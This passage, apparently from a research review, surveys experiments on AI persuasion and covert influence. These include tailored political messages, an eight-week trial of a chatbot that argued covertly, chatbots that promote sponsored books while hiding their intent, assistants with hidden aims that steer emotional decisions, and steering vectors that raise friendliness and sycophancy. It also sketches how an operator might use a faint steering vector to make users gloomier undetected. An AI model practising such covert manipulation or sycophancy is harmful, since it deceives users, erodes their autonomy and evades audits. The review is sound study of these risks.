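The studies disagree partly because they compared tailored messages with different things. The 81% figure from the debates compares GPT-4 plus personal data with a human who had none, so it combines the benefit of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Comparing accurately tailored messages only with mismatched ones can also mislead, because tailoring can look very effective even when a generic message works better. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, the generic message on NATO moved opinions by 8.37 points, accurately tailored messages by 5.62 and falsely tailored ones by only 0.96. Tailoring therefore made the messages less persuasive, and the accurate data mostly limited that loss. The researchers suggest that GPT-4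 may rely on stereotypes of groups such as young Democrats, and so write messages that put off real members of those groups.

The studies also gave the models different data. In a published letter, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that simple demographic facts could be expected to produce a null result, and that rich psychological data would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), answered that facts like party and age strongly shape political views, and that campaigns can obtain them. They agreed that GPT-4 had not tailored its messages much, but added that some of the studies cited against them had not directly measured attitude change. The 2025 experiments weaken Teeny and Matz's argument somewhat, because a person's own reasons for a view should be more useful to a persuader than their age. However, the models in those experiments were not given a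 personality profile, let alone months of private conversation.

Unlike a written advert, even an "untailored" chatbot can learn about the person during a conversation and respond to the objections they raise. Conversation experiments therefore measure only what personal data adds to what people reveal anyway, and 0.43 points may be a poor measure of the total value of knowing someone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. Some of that gain may come from adapting to the person, though a nine-minute conversation also has room for more arguments. Argyle and colleagues found no such gain, but their conversations lasted a few minutes at most.

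Sample size probably explains much of the rest. The debate study held only 50 debates in each of its 12 conditions, so its estimates of how much the background facts helped were imprecise. The best current estimate is that such facts give a political persuader a real but small advantage, and that clumsy tailoring can make a message less persuasive overall.

### More claims, more persuasion

The same 2025 experiments found other methods that increased persuasiveness more than personalisation did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product) were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, about eight times the benefit of personalisation. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.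 This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models and less to that of the most advanced commercial ones.

Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points of persuasion compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Prompts to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values were less effective. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points. The conditions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

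*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and members of the public by 8.2. After about eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

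The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace, roughly 50 words every 90 seconds. Without the limits, it wrote almost 300 words at a time with almost no delay and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

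The evidence that the quantity of information explains persuasion is strong but incomplete. Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies reduced the number of claims it made, but participants also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. Their ratings of its arguments fell further. Prompting for information also doesn't make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using the same information prompt as the 2025 experiments. The prompt made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive. With GPT-4.1, however, the share of people who took the chatbot's side rose by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 under a plain instruction to persuade.

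The comparison with experts also tested behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. Participants rated the AI higher for stirring their emotions, but they also rated it higher on all 13 other questions about its methods, so the ratings may just reflect that it had convinced them.

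### From opinions to moods

Most of these numbers are weak evidence about the woman and her gloomy assistant. They measure changes in opinion, usually within minutes of a single conversation with a stranger, and such changes appear to last much longer than changes in mood. A month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion remained. If the shift faded by the same proportion each day, about 97% of it carried over from one day to the next, whereas the diary and interview studies of mood suggest 8% to 45%. By the earlier formula, the effect of a constant daily push would level off at 30 to 35 times the size of a single push for an opinion, but at less than twice that size for a mood.

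That calculation overstates the effect on opinions in one respect, because a chatbot would run out of new arguments about the same policy. It also simplifies by assuming a steady loss of 3% a day. Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. At that rate, virtually nothing would have been left. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. An eight-week trial of covert persuasion has since begun to test this, again with opinions.

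The mechanism behind political persuasion may not apply to emotional manipulation either. If AI persuades mainly by making many claims, that ability would be of little use to an assistant that only makes its replies slightly gloomier. Such an assistant would depend on tone, emphasis and timing, and the experiments on political persuasion provide almost no evidence about whether those change how people feel. It is easier to imagine the selection method from 2025 being used for this purpose. A company that could predict which of a dozen replies would most change a user's opinion could, in principle, train the same kind of program to predict which reply would lower her mood or bring her back the next day. It would need data on moods or return visits, and companies routinely record return visits.

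A better reason to think that personal knowledge might matter more for mood than for politics is that the same message may affect different people's moods in different ways. Tailoring helps only when people's responses differ, and Hackenburg and colleagues take the small benefit they found as a sign that people respond to political arguments in broadly similar ways. By contrast, a reminder about the number of other applicants may lead one person to prepare and keep another awake worrying. The findings that Eldar and colleagues reviewed on emotionally unstable people also suggest that moods respond differently.

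A person's state also varies from day to day, and the facts used in these experiments, such as age and party, hardly capture that. A long-term assistant can often tell from what its user writes, and when, that she is tired, lonely or worried. Its memory of earlier conversations is also a form of personalisation, and may show which comforting or discouraging remarks affected her before. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring might have worked better with some hard-to-obtain piece of background information or with repeated contact, and a long-term assistant has both.

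None of the experiments described above had the model adapt to a measurement of participants' current emotional state. The small benefit of demographic facts therefore doesn't mean that knowing someone's emotional state would also add little. But it isn't evidence of a large effect either, and the NATO messages show that a model can badly misjudge what will appeal to someone.

Hackenburg and Margetts' false-fact condition suggests how to test this directly. Volunteers could rate their mood before each conversation with an assistant that tries to cheer them up, which is easier to justify than trying to make them sad. The researchers would randomly give the assistant the true rating, a rating from another day or no rating. If people felt better afterwards when the assistant had the true rating than when it had none, knowing their current mood would have helped it beyond what it could pick up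 from the conversation. The results with the wrong rating would show how much harm a misreading does.

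## An eight-week trial of a chatbot that argued covertly

Most experiments on tailored messages lasted a few minutes, and the chatbots in them argued openly for a position. The closest test of slow, hidden influence is the trial in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Participants encountered the arguments during ordinary chatbot use over eight weeks, though the trial measured their opinions rather than their moods.

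The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot built to argue covertly against each user's existing view of an economic policy, but only when the subject came up by itself. If the policy were a higher minimum wage, for example, and a supporter asked for help with a café's budget, the reply might dwell on how many small firms struggle with labour costs. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

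Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect was about ten or twenty times as large, depending on the measure.

The smaller figure is hard to tell from zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a plain comparison of two such groups has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.09 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions narrows the margin, but the confidence interval would exclude zero only if those opinions predicted the later ones very closely (a correlation above about 0.9). The trial is better evidence that the covert effect was not large, since an effect much above 0.12 SD would be difficult to reconcile with the result.

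The timing probably favoured the open conversation, because it came after the ordinary chatbot use and its effect may have had little time to fade before participants gave their final answers. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about two-fifths of such an effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD would shrink to around 0.14 SD, still four times the covert effect.

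### Why did covert argument do so little?

The simplest explanation is a low dose. People ask chatbots about recipes, emails and code, and many may go eight weeks without mentioning any particular economic policy. The earlier formula for accumulation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that 97% of a shift in opinion carries over from one day to the next, as the 2025 experiments suggest, and that the subject comes up at random moments. About half of the average shift would then remain at the end of the trial. The total of 0.034 SD is compatible with very different combinations of frequency and strength:

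| How often the subject came up in eight weeks | Implied shift each time | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Once for every five users | 0.35 SD | About the same |
| Once per user | 0.07 SD | One-fifth |
| Twice per user | 0.035 SD | One-tenth |
| Every week | 0.009 SD | One-fortieth |
| Every day | 0.001 SD | Less than one-250th |

If the subject came up only once or twice, a few slanted remarks in a reply about something else had a tenth to a fifth of the effect of a whole persuasive conversation. That would be quite impressive, and the trial would mainly show that the chatbot had few opportunities to argue. If the subject came up every week, the trial would show that covert argument is weak even when the chatbot has opportunities to use it.

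Having to hide its aim probably weakened the chatbot's arguments too. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how concealment affects persuasion in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When the researchers also told the chatbot to conceal its intent, 40.7% did.

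Arguing covertly therefore reduced the chatbot's advantage over the search page by about half. If political arguments weaken at the same rate, concealment explains a factor of two, not a factor of ten or more. The loss may be greater in politics, however, because AI seems to persuade people about politics mainly by making many factual claims, and a chatbot can hardly include dozens of claims about wages in a café's budget without revealing that it is arguing for something.

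A chatbot's slant may not affect people's opinions if the chatbot doesn't argue for it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models shifted people's opinions when researchers instructed the models to argue for a side. The models' ordinary informative answers had no detectable effect, although the models had measurable political leanings.

People might also have resisted the chatbot's arguments. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot that argued about defence spending shifted moderates, while people with strong views were more likely to hold firm or move the other way. But resistance is unlikely to be the main reason for the eight-week trial's result. Random assignment gave all three groups a similar mix of stubborn and persuadable people, and the open conversation still moved its group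 by 0.36 SD, even though those participants could see what the chatbot was trying to do. Some of them may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That could have inflated the 0.36 SD figure, but it would not explain why the other figure was so small.

People may even resist chatbots less than they resist each other. In *From People to Prompts*, the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino (2026) describes studies in which participants talked to a language model about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. The effect may be weaker on issues people care about, since few would defend their opinions on these questions for long.

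### Which of these limits would also apply to mood?

An assistant could try to affect someone's mood in any conversation, because every reply has a tone, even one about recipes or code. The woman who talks to her assistant each evening would be exposed to this about 56 times in eight weeks, whereas a covert political persuader, which has to wait for its subject to come up, might get one or two chances.

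However, moods fade much faster than opinions. Keeping her mood 0.034 SD lower would take a push of 0.02 to 0.03 SD every day, whereas an average of about 0.001 SD a day would have been enough to produce the same total shift in opinion. More frequent contact therefore helps a mood manipulator less than one might expect.

Concealment limits both kinds of influence. An assistant that was gloomy about every topic would soon seem broken, so a covert one has to stay within the range of what a tactful friend might say. How much influence it would lose by doing so is unknown. The 50% loss in the bookshop experiment is only a rough guide, because that chatbot had to hide a preference for particular products. Gloominess has no such obvious target, and a user could easily mistake it for realism or sympathy.

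Users would probably resist emotional manipulation differently from covert argument. A user can dispute a claim about the minimum wage, but a discouraging tone contains no claim to dispute. She can still stop using the assistant if talking to it makes her feel worse. Quitting would limit an assistant that makes people sad more than one that comforts them too much, unless sadness itself brings people back.

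### Why laboratory effects shrink outside the laboratory

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because chatbots cannot make people sit through an openly persuasive conversation. Participants in an experiment have agreed to take part and are usually paid. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory studies mostly measure acceptance. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues included the cost of reaching people, they estimated, according to Simon, that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, which is cheaper than traditional campaigning at $100, but not dramatically so.

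The 2026 US midterm elections offer some evidence on how hard the first step is. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) cites a campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated adverts, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by around four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and adverts don't involve a conversation with the voter.

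Covert persuasion has a weak effect per person, but it reaches people who would never accept an invitation to a debate. Few of the voters contacted for an open conversation replied. If every voter who replied had moved as much as the participants in the open conversation, the average effect across everyone contacted would have been about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1 point from eight weeks of covert argument. To match the covert effect, an open persuader would need about one in twenty users to agree to a conversation, or about one in eleven if we use the opinion scale instead of the yes-or-no question.

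The attention bottleneck hardly protects people who already talk to an assistant every day, because they open the app themselves and want to read the reply. The chatbot in the trial also waited for users to bring up the policy. A less cautious operator could have its chatbot bring it up first, at a greater risk of discovery.

A shift of 1 percentage point could still matter to an operator with many users. If 10 million people use an assistant and half of them oppose a policy the operator favours, changing the minds of 1% of those opponents would win over 50,000 people. The trial's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions and would not have moved public opinion in this way.

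The same arithmetic applies to mood. If the mood of all 10 million users fell by 0.034 SD, the number below the previous cutoff for the lowest tenth would rise from 1 million to about 1.06 million. Most of the extra 60,000 would already have been close to that cutoff, and nobody, including them, could tell that the assistant had moved them below it.

### Do people notice hidden steering?

In the bookshop experiment, only 22.3% of people who talked to the promotional chatbot reported noticing any bias, and only 14.6% did when it also concealed its intent. Those who noticed could usually name a promoted book, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias in the first place. When Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without these measures, a difference that could be due to chance.

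In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas about either money or emotional problems such as conflicts with others. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, which in the emotional scenarios were disengaging, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI, and rated them again. Some talked to a neutral assistant, some to an assistant with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and some to an assistant with the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

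In the emotional scenarios, 42.3% of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% after one with the neutral assistant. In the financial scenarios, the figures were about 61% and 28% (the abstract gives a slightly higher figure for the manipulative assistant and about 36% for the neutral one). The list of tactics did not clearly change how many decisions shifted, so an operator would not need expertise in psychology.

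Of the participants who received harmful advice on emotional problems, 86.4% still found the assistant helpful, almost the same as the 87.1% for the neutral assistant. Only 8.1% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, or 9.7% when the assistant had the list of tactics, compared with 2.5% for the neutral assistant. These differences could be due to chance. Participants were more suspicious about money, where up to 28.9% mentioned such signs. The researchers did not ask directly about ulterior motives, so more participants may have had doubts they didn't mention.

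These results are worrying for anyone who relies on users to report emotional manipulation, but they come from short conversations about invented problems. People may be more careless with a hypothetical quarrel than with a real one. On the other hand, the researchers screened out people whose physical or mental health made them vulnerable to distress, and those people might be easier to influence. The study measured which option participants preferred, not how they felt.

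A chatbot could also adapt to feelings that the user has not mentioned. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and choose a suitable tone. The researchers told participants about the sensing only midway through the session. Across the whole session, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with the data and 26% of those without. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they had no visible clue to which conversations used the data. The study was very small, and the chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data, so it's unclear what caused the difference. Still, it is a first sign that a person's momentary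 state might be more useful to a persuader than their age or political party.

Detecting a manipulative tactic also doesn't show whether it worked. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they asked chatbots, most of which had hidden incentives, for everyday advice. Scores from four existing automated methods for detecting or rating manipulation and persuasion did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved.

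### Analysts who followed a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether professionals are better at keeping their own judgement. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The analysts had about an hour to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then had to recommend expanding or ending the programme.

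Along the way, the analysts faced four choices, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Unknown to the analysts, a virtual coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour for each choice. The agent also had hidden instructions to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

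The analysts chose the answer the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 15% does not measure how many people noticed the influence. The agent argued for its preferences openly, and someone who finds an argument convincing will normally repeat the argument without naming its source. The analysts could not see that a coin flip had chosen the agent's side. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or simply went along, which is reasonable if both answers are acceptable and time is short. The sample was also small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants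 had started, but an effect of 72 points is too large for either problem to explain away.

The agent swayed expert analysts this much in an hour, whereas eight weeks of covert argument barely changed people's views on a policy. Differences between the two studies could explain this. The analysts had to choose something, and most had probably never thought about how this particular cooperative should measure its yields. The agent was present at every decision, and the researchers recorded the analysts' choices. The people in the eight-week trial already had an opinion, could keep it without consequence, and may hardly ever have discussed it with the chatbot.

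Results from the analysts' trial point partly in the same direction. The agent's preference shifted the final recommendation by only 17 points, which could be due to chance. By then the analysts had their own estimate, although the agent had helped to shape it through the earlier choices. But on the four technical questions, the agent's preference raised by 53 points the chance that analysts would abandon a side they had already taken. A position adopted a few minutes ago is presumably easier to give up than a political view held for years.

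This distinction suggests that a mood manipulator might have the most influence on questions a person hasn't settled. The woman in the earlier example may have firm views about taxes, but she doesn't yet know whether her sister's silence means anger or just a busy week. Both readings are defensible, and the assistant is there while she decides. If it consistently favours the gloomier one, she may adopt that reading and later remember it as her own. Neither Sabour and colleagues nor the analysts' trial addressed whether a series of such readings would lower a person's mood for longer than an evening.

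## Four-week trials of friendly chatbots

Several recent trials have measured participants' feelings directly, after single conversations and again after weeks of daily use. Their chatbots were friendly and did not try to make anyone feel worse, so the trials can't show whether a chatbot can covertly lower people's mood. They do show whether small daily improvements in mood add up, which is much the same question in the opposite direction.

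*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these trials. The researchers were mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

### Friendliness as a dose

The researchers studied relationship-seeking AI, meaning a chatbot that acts like a friend by joking, talking as if it had feelings and a past, revealing more about itself over time and taking an interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding chatbot is cool and formal. A system prompt can produce either style, but users can undo its effect. When simulated users asked prompted models to change their manner halfway through a conversation, the models' friendliness scores moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

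Kirk and colleagues therefore changed the model from the inside, with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers, and the last one produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations partway through. If h stands for the activations at one layer and v for the vector, the next layer receives

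h + λv

The multiplier λ sets the dose. At zero the model behaves as usual, positive values make it friendlier and negative values make it colder.

To find v, the researchers assembled nearly 16,000 training examples, each with a friendly and a cold reply to the same message. A training program then adjusted only the numbers in v, until adding the vector to the model made the friendly replies more probable and subtracting it made the cold ones more probable. The researchers applied the vector at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. With the vector applied, simulated requests to change style moved the model's friendliness by less than 0.25 points. In a separate study, 297 people rated conversations generated at different doses of the vector. Their friendliness ratings rose steadily with the dose, and the text remained coherent.

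The vector that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. Some of the effects attributed to friendliness may therefore be due to sycophancy.

The method would also suit a covert operator. A company that runs its own model could train a steering vector on pairs of gloomy and neutral replies, then apply it very weakly. An investigator who read the system prompt would find no instruction to be gloomy.

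### Mood rose after conversations but not over the month

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses between −1 and +1. They also randomised whether participants discussed their own lives and emotions or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

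The researchers paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and 91% of those who started took part in the final session. The payments gave people who found their chatbot dull or irritating a reason to keep talking to it that ordinary users don't have.

The roughly 997 people who discussed their own lives also rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation. The friendly versions (λ above zero) left them feeling 2.53 points more positive on a 100-point scale than the cold versions (λ below zero), with a 95% confidence interval of 1.37 to 3.69. This benefit shrank over the month, as mood after a friendly conversation fell by 0.12 points per session. Mood after a cold conversation fell by 0.04 points per session, a decline that could be due to chance.

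Other ratings followed different courses. In this table, the figures marked "about" assume that the reported trends were straight lines:

| Outcome (0 to 100) | Friendly minus cold, on average | From first to last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | about 3.3 to 1.8 |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | 11 to 4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | about 11.5 to 9 |
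| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | about 4.7 to 7.4 |

Before and after the month, participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being, which the researchers combined into a score for emotional health. The friendly and cold groups differed by 0.00 SD on this score, with a confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05. They differed by 0.04 SD on a similar score for social health, based on loneliness and social connections, which could be due to chance.

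This result is what one would expect if changes in mood fade as quickly as the diary and interview studies suggest. If the mood ratings had an SD of 20 points, each friendly conversation lifted mood by about 0.13 SD. If 90% of each lift had lasted until the next day, the friendly group should have finished roughly 0.8 SD ahead, by the earlier carry-over formula. The questionnaires would very probably have detected a difference that large. The calculation is rough, because the questionnaires cover more than mood and half of the participants never rated their momentary affect. Still, a daily push more than ten times as strong as the one assumed for the gloomy assistant had no detectable effect after four weeks.

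The 2.53 points are adjusted for how people felt before each conversation, so they exclude any effect left over from earlier days. The same data would allow a closer test of whether the lifts accumulated. If they had, people with friendly chatbots would have started their later sessions in a better mood than people with cold ones.

There is some reason to think the result for warmth would carry over to gloom. In the study by Lücke and colleagues, negative feelings faded slightly faster than positive ones over the course of a day. People's emotional health was also no worse after a month with a cold chatbot than after a month with a friendly one, which hints that an unpleasant tone needn't do lasting harm. But coldness is different from gloom, since a curt reply about a job application doesn't dwell on how many other people have applied, as a gloomy one might.

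The topic of conversation did affect emotional health. After a month, people who discussed their own lives had emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed policy (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). This difference is about as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook for five weeks. There was no such difference after a single session, so the effect seems to have required repeated conversations.

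It's less clear whether the personal conversations did harm or the political ones did good. Compared with people who had one session, the personal group was no different after a month (0.01 SD), while the political group was 0.09 SD better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. However, they recruited the one-session group separately and didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The confidence interval printed for the political group, 0.08 to 0.25, also probably contains a misprint, because it is far from centred on 0.09.

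### Less liking, more attachment

The loss of appeal in the table is an example of habituation. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the friendly chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the groups. Apparently, the novelty of a friendly manner wore off and people came to appreciate a chatbot that simply answered.

The relief people get from talking to a chatbot may start to shrink within a week of daily chats. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports an experiment in which people's loneliness fell by an average of 7.6 points after each chatbot session, but the drop became about 0.4 points smaller each day. This might be partly because people who start a session less lonely have less room to improve.

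People grew more attached to the chatbots even as the chatbots' appeal faded. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking people each Friday whether they felt sad that their conversations with the AI were finished for the week. Average distress was 6.04 points higher with friendly chatbots. It rose in every group over the month, and somewhat faster in the friendly ones. People with friendly chatbots also relied on them more (+2.71 points), found it easier to tell them personal things (+2.47) and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (+5.83). A single session with a friendly chatbot had no detectable effect on people's inclination to seek AI companionship a month later.

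The trial's behavioural test was less conclusive. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Overall, 44% chose to say goodbye, but on average people with friendly chatbots did so no more often than people with cold ones. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, though this again compares people from two separately recruited studies.

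The effects on attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. The friendliest version did worse, perhaps because people were put off by a chatbot that gushed or claimed to have lived a life. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median model from 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the peak. In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot had less influence when it hid its aim, but here a moderately friendly manner was both less noticeable and more effective than a very friendly one, which suggests that effective manipulation may not be conspicuous.

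Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a combination that researchers associate with addiction. They fitted one trend to each person's separation distress and another to how likeable and engaging the person found the chatbot. In 23% of people, the first trend rose and the second fell. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one. The figure was one more for every 11 when the study compared people who discussed their own lives with a friendly chatbot to people who discussed policy with a cold one.

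The researchers call this pattern "dependency", which is a strong word for it. A participant counts as dependent if one line slopes slightly up and the other slightly down, and much of the overall rise in separation distress came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. These weaknesses apply equally to the friendly and cold groups, so they don't explain the difference between them. But they mean that the extra person in 23 may not have had a problem.

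Some attachment may also come from any pleasant daily routine. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Kirk and colleagues' comparison of friendly and cold chatbots avoids this problem, because both groups had the same routine.

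Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that fading pleasure and growing attachment are not necessarily unhealthy. The excitement of a new friendship also fades. But they argue that people should feel more understood as a relationship deepens, whereas participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all groups. At the end of the month, people still felt considerably better understood by friendly chatbots than by cold ones, so the case for calling the attachment hollow depends more on this decline than on how understood people felt.

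The two kinds of outcome gave different results, which matters for detecting slow manipulation. Someone who had checked only the emotional health questionnaires would have concluded that a month with a friendly chatbot made no difference. But an operator that wants people to keep their subscriptions may only need them to miss the assistant, without any lasting change in their mood.

### Memory had little effect

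Kirk and colleagues also tested a simple form of memory, which might help a long-term assistant influence its user. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarised the facts, preferences and emotions the user had mentioned and the advice they had received. The researchers added these summaries to the chatbot's instructions for the next day.

People gave chatbots with a memory an average of 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, and chatbots without one 33.0. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and less like a tool (+2.98 points), and made AI seem somewhat more conscious (+4.53).

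One possible reason is that warmth already gave people the impression of being known. Even among chatbots with no memory, users rated the friendly ones 13.2 points higher than the cold ones for seeming to remember. The trial also used memory only to give the chatbot things to talk about. It did not test the more worrying use, in which a chatbot tracks how its remarks affect the user's mood and chooses new ones on that basis.

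### A trial in which everyone had a chatbot

Earlier in 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial of similar length, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Alongside the trial, OpenAI analysed real ChatGPT conversations in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025).

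The version released in March 2025 reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that the advantage shrank among heavy users. It also linked personal topics to slightly more loneliness. In the revised version, none of the randomly assigned conditions had a significant effect. Results that depend on how heavily people used the chatbot were less secure from the start, because participants chose how much to use it after they were assigned to a group.

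The remaining finding was a correlation. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse, whichever version they had. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or a bad month may cause both. The Facebook study by Allcott and colleagues showed how misleading such comparisons can be.

The randomised part of the trial also could not show whether daily chatbot conversations make people lonelier, because it had no group without a chatbot. If the conversations had made everyone a little lonelier, comparing the nine groups would not have revealed it. Comparing each person's answers before and after the month doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect, since loneliness also changes with the season, people's circumstances and the experience of being in a study.

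The topic of conversation did appear to affect whom people said they would choose for talking about personal issues. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed these choices among the same 981 people. Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned to personal topics and by 9.5 among those with open-ended conversations, but fell by 1.2 among those assigned to non-personal topics.

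Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, these differences are better evidence than the correlation with heavy use. However, the groups already differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI. Random assignment rarely produces so large a gap between groups of this size. The analysis adjusts for the gap, and a group that starts unusually high by chance would normally drift back down, not rise further. The answers were also only stated preferences, and nobody checked whom participants confided in afterwards.

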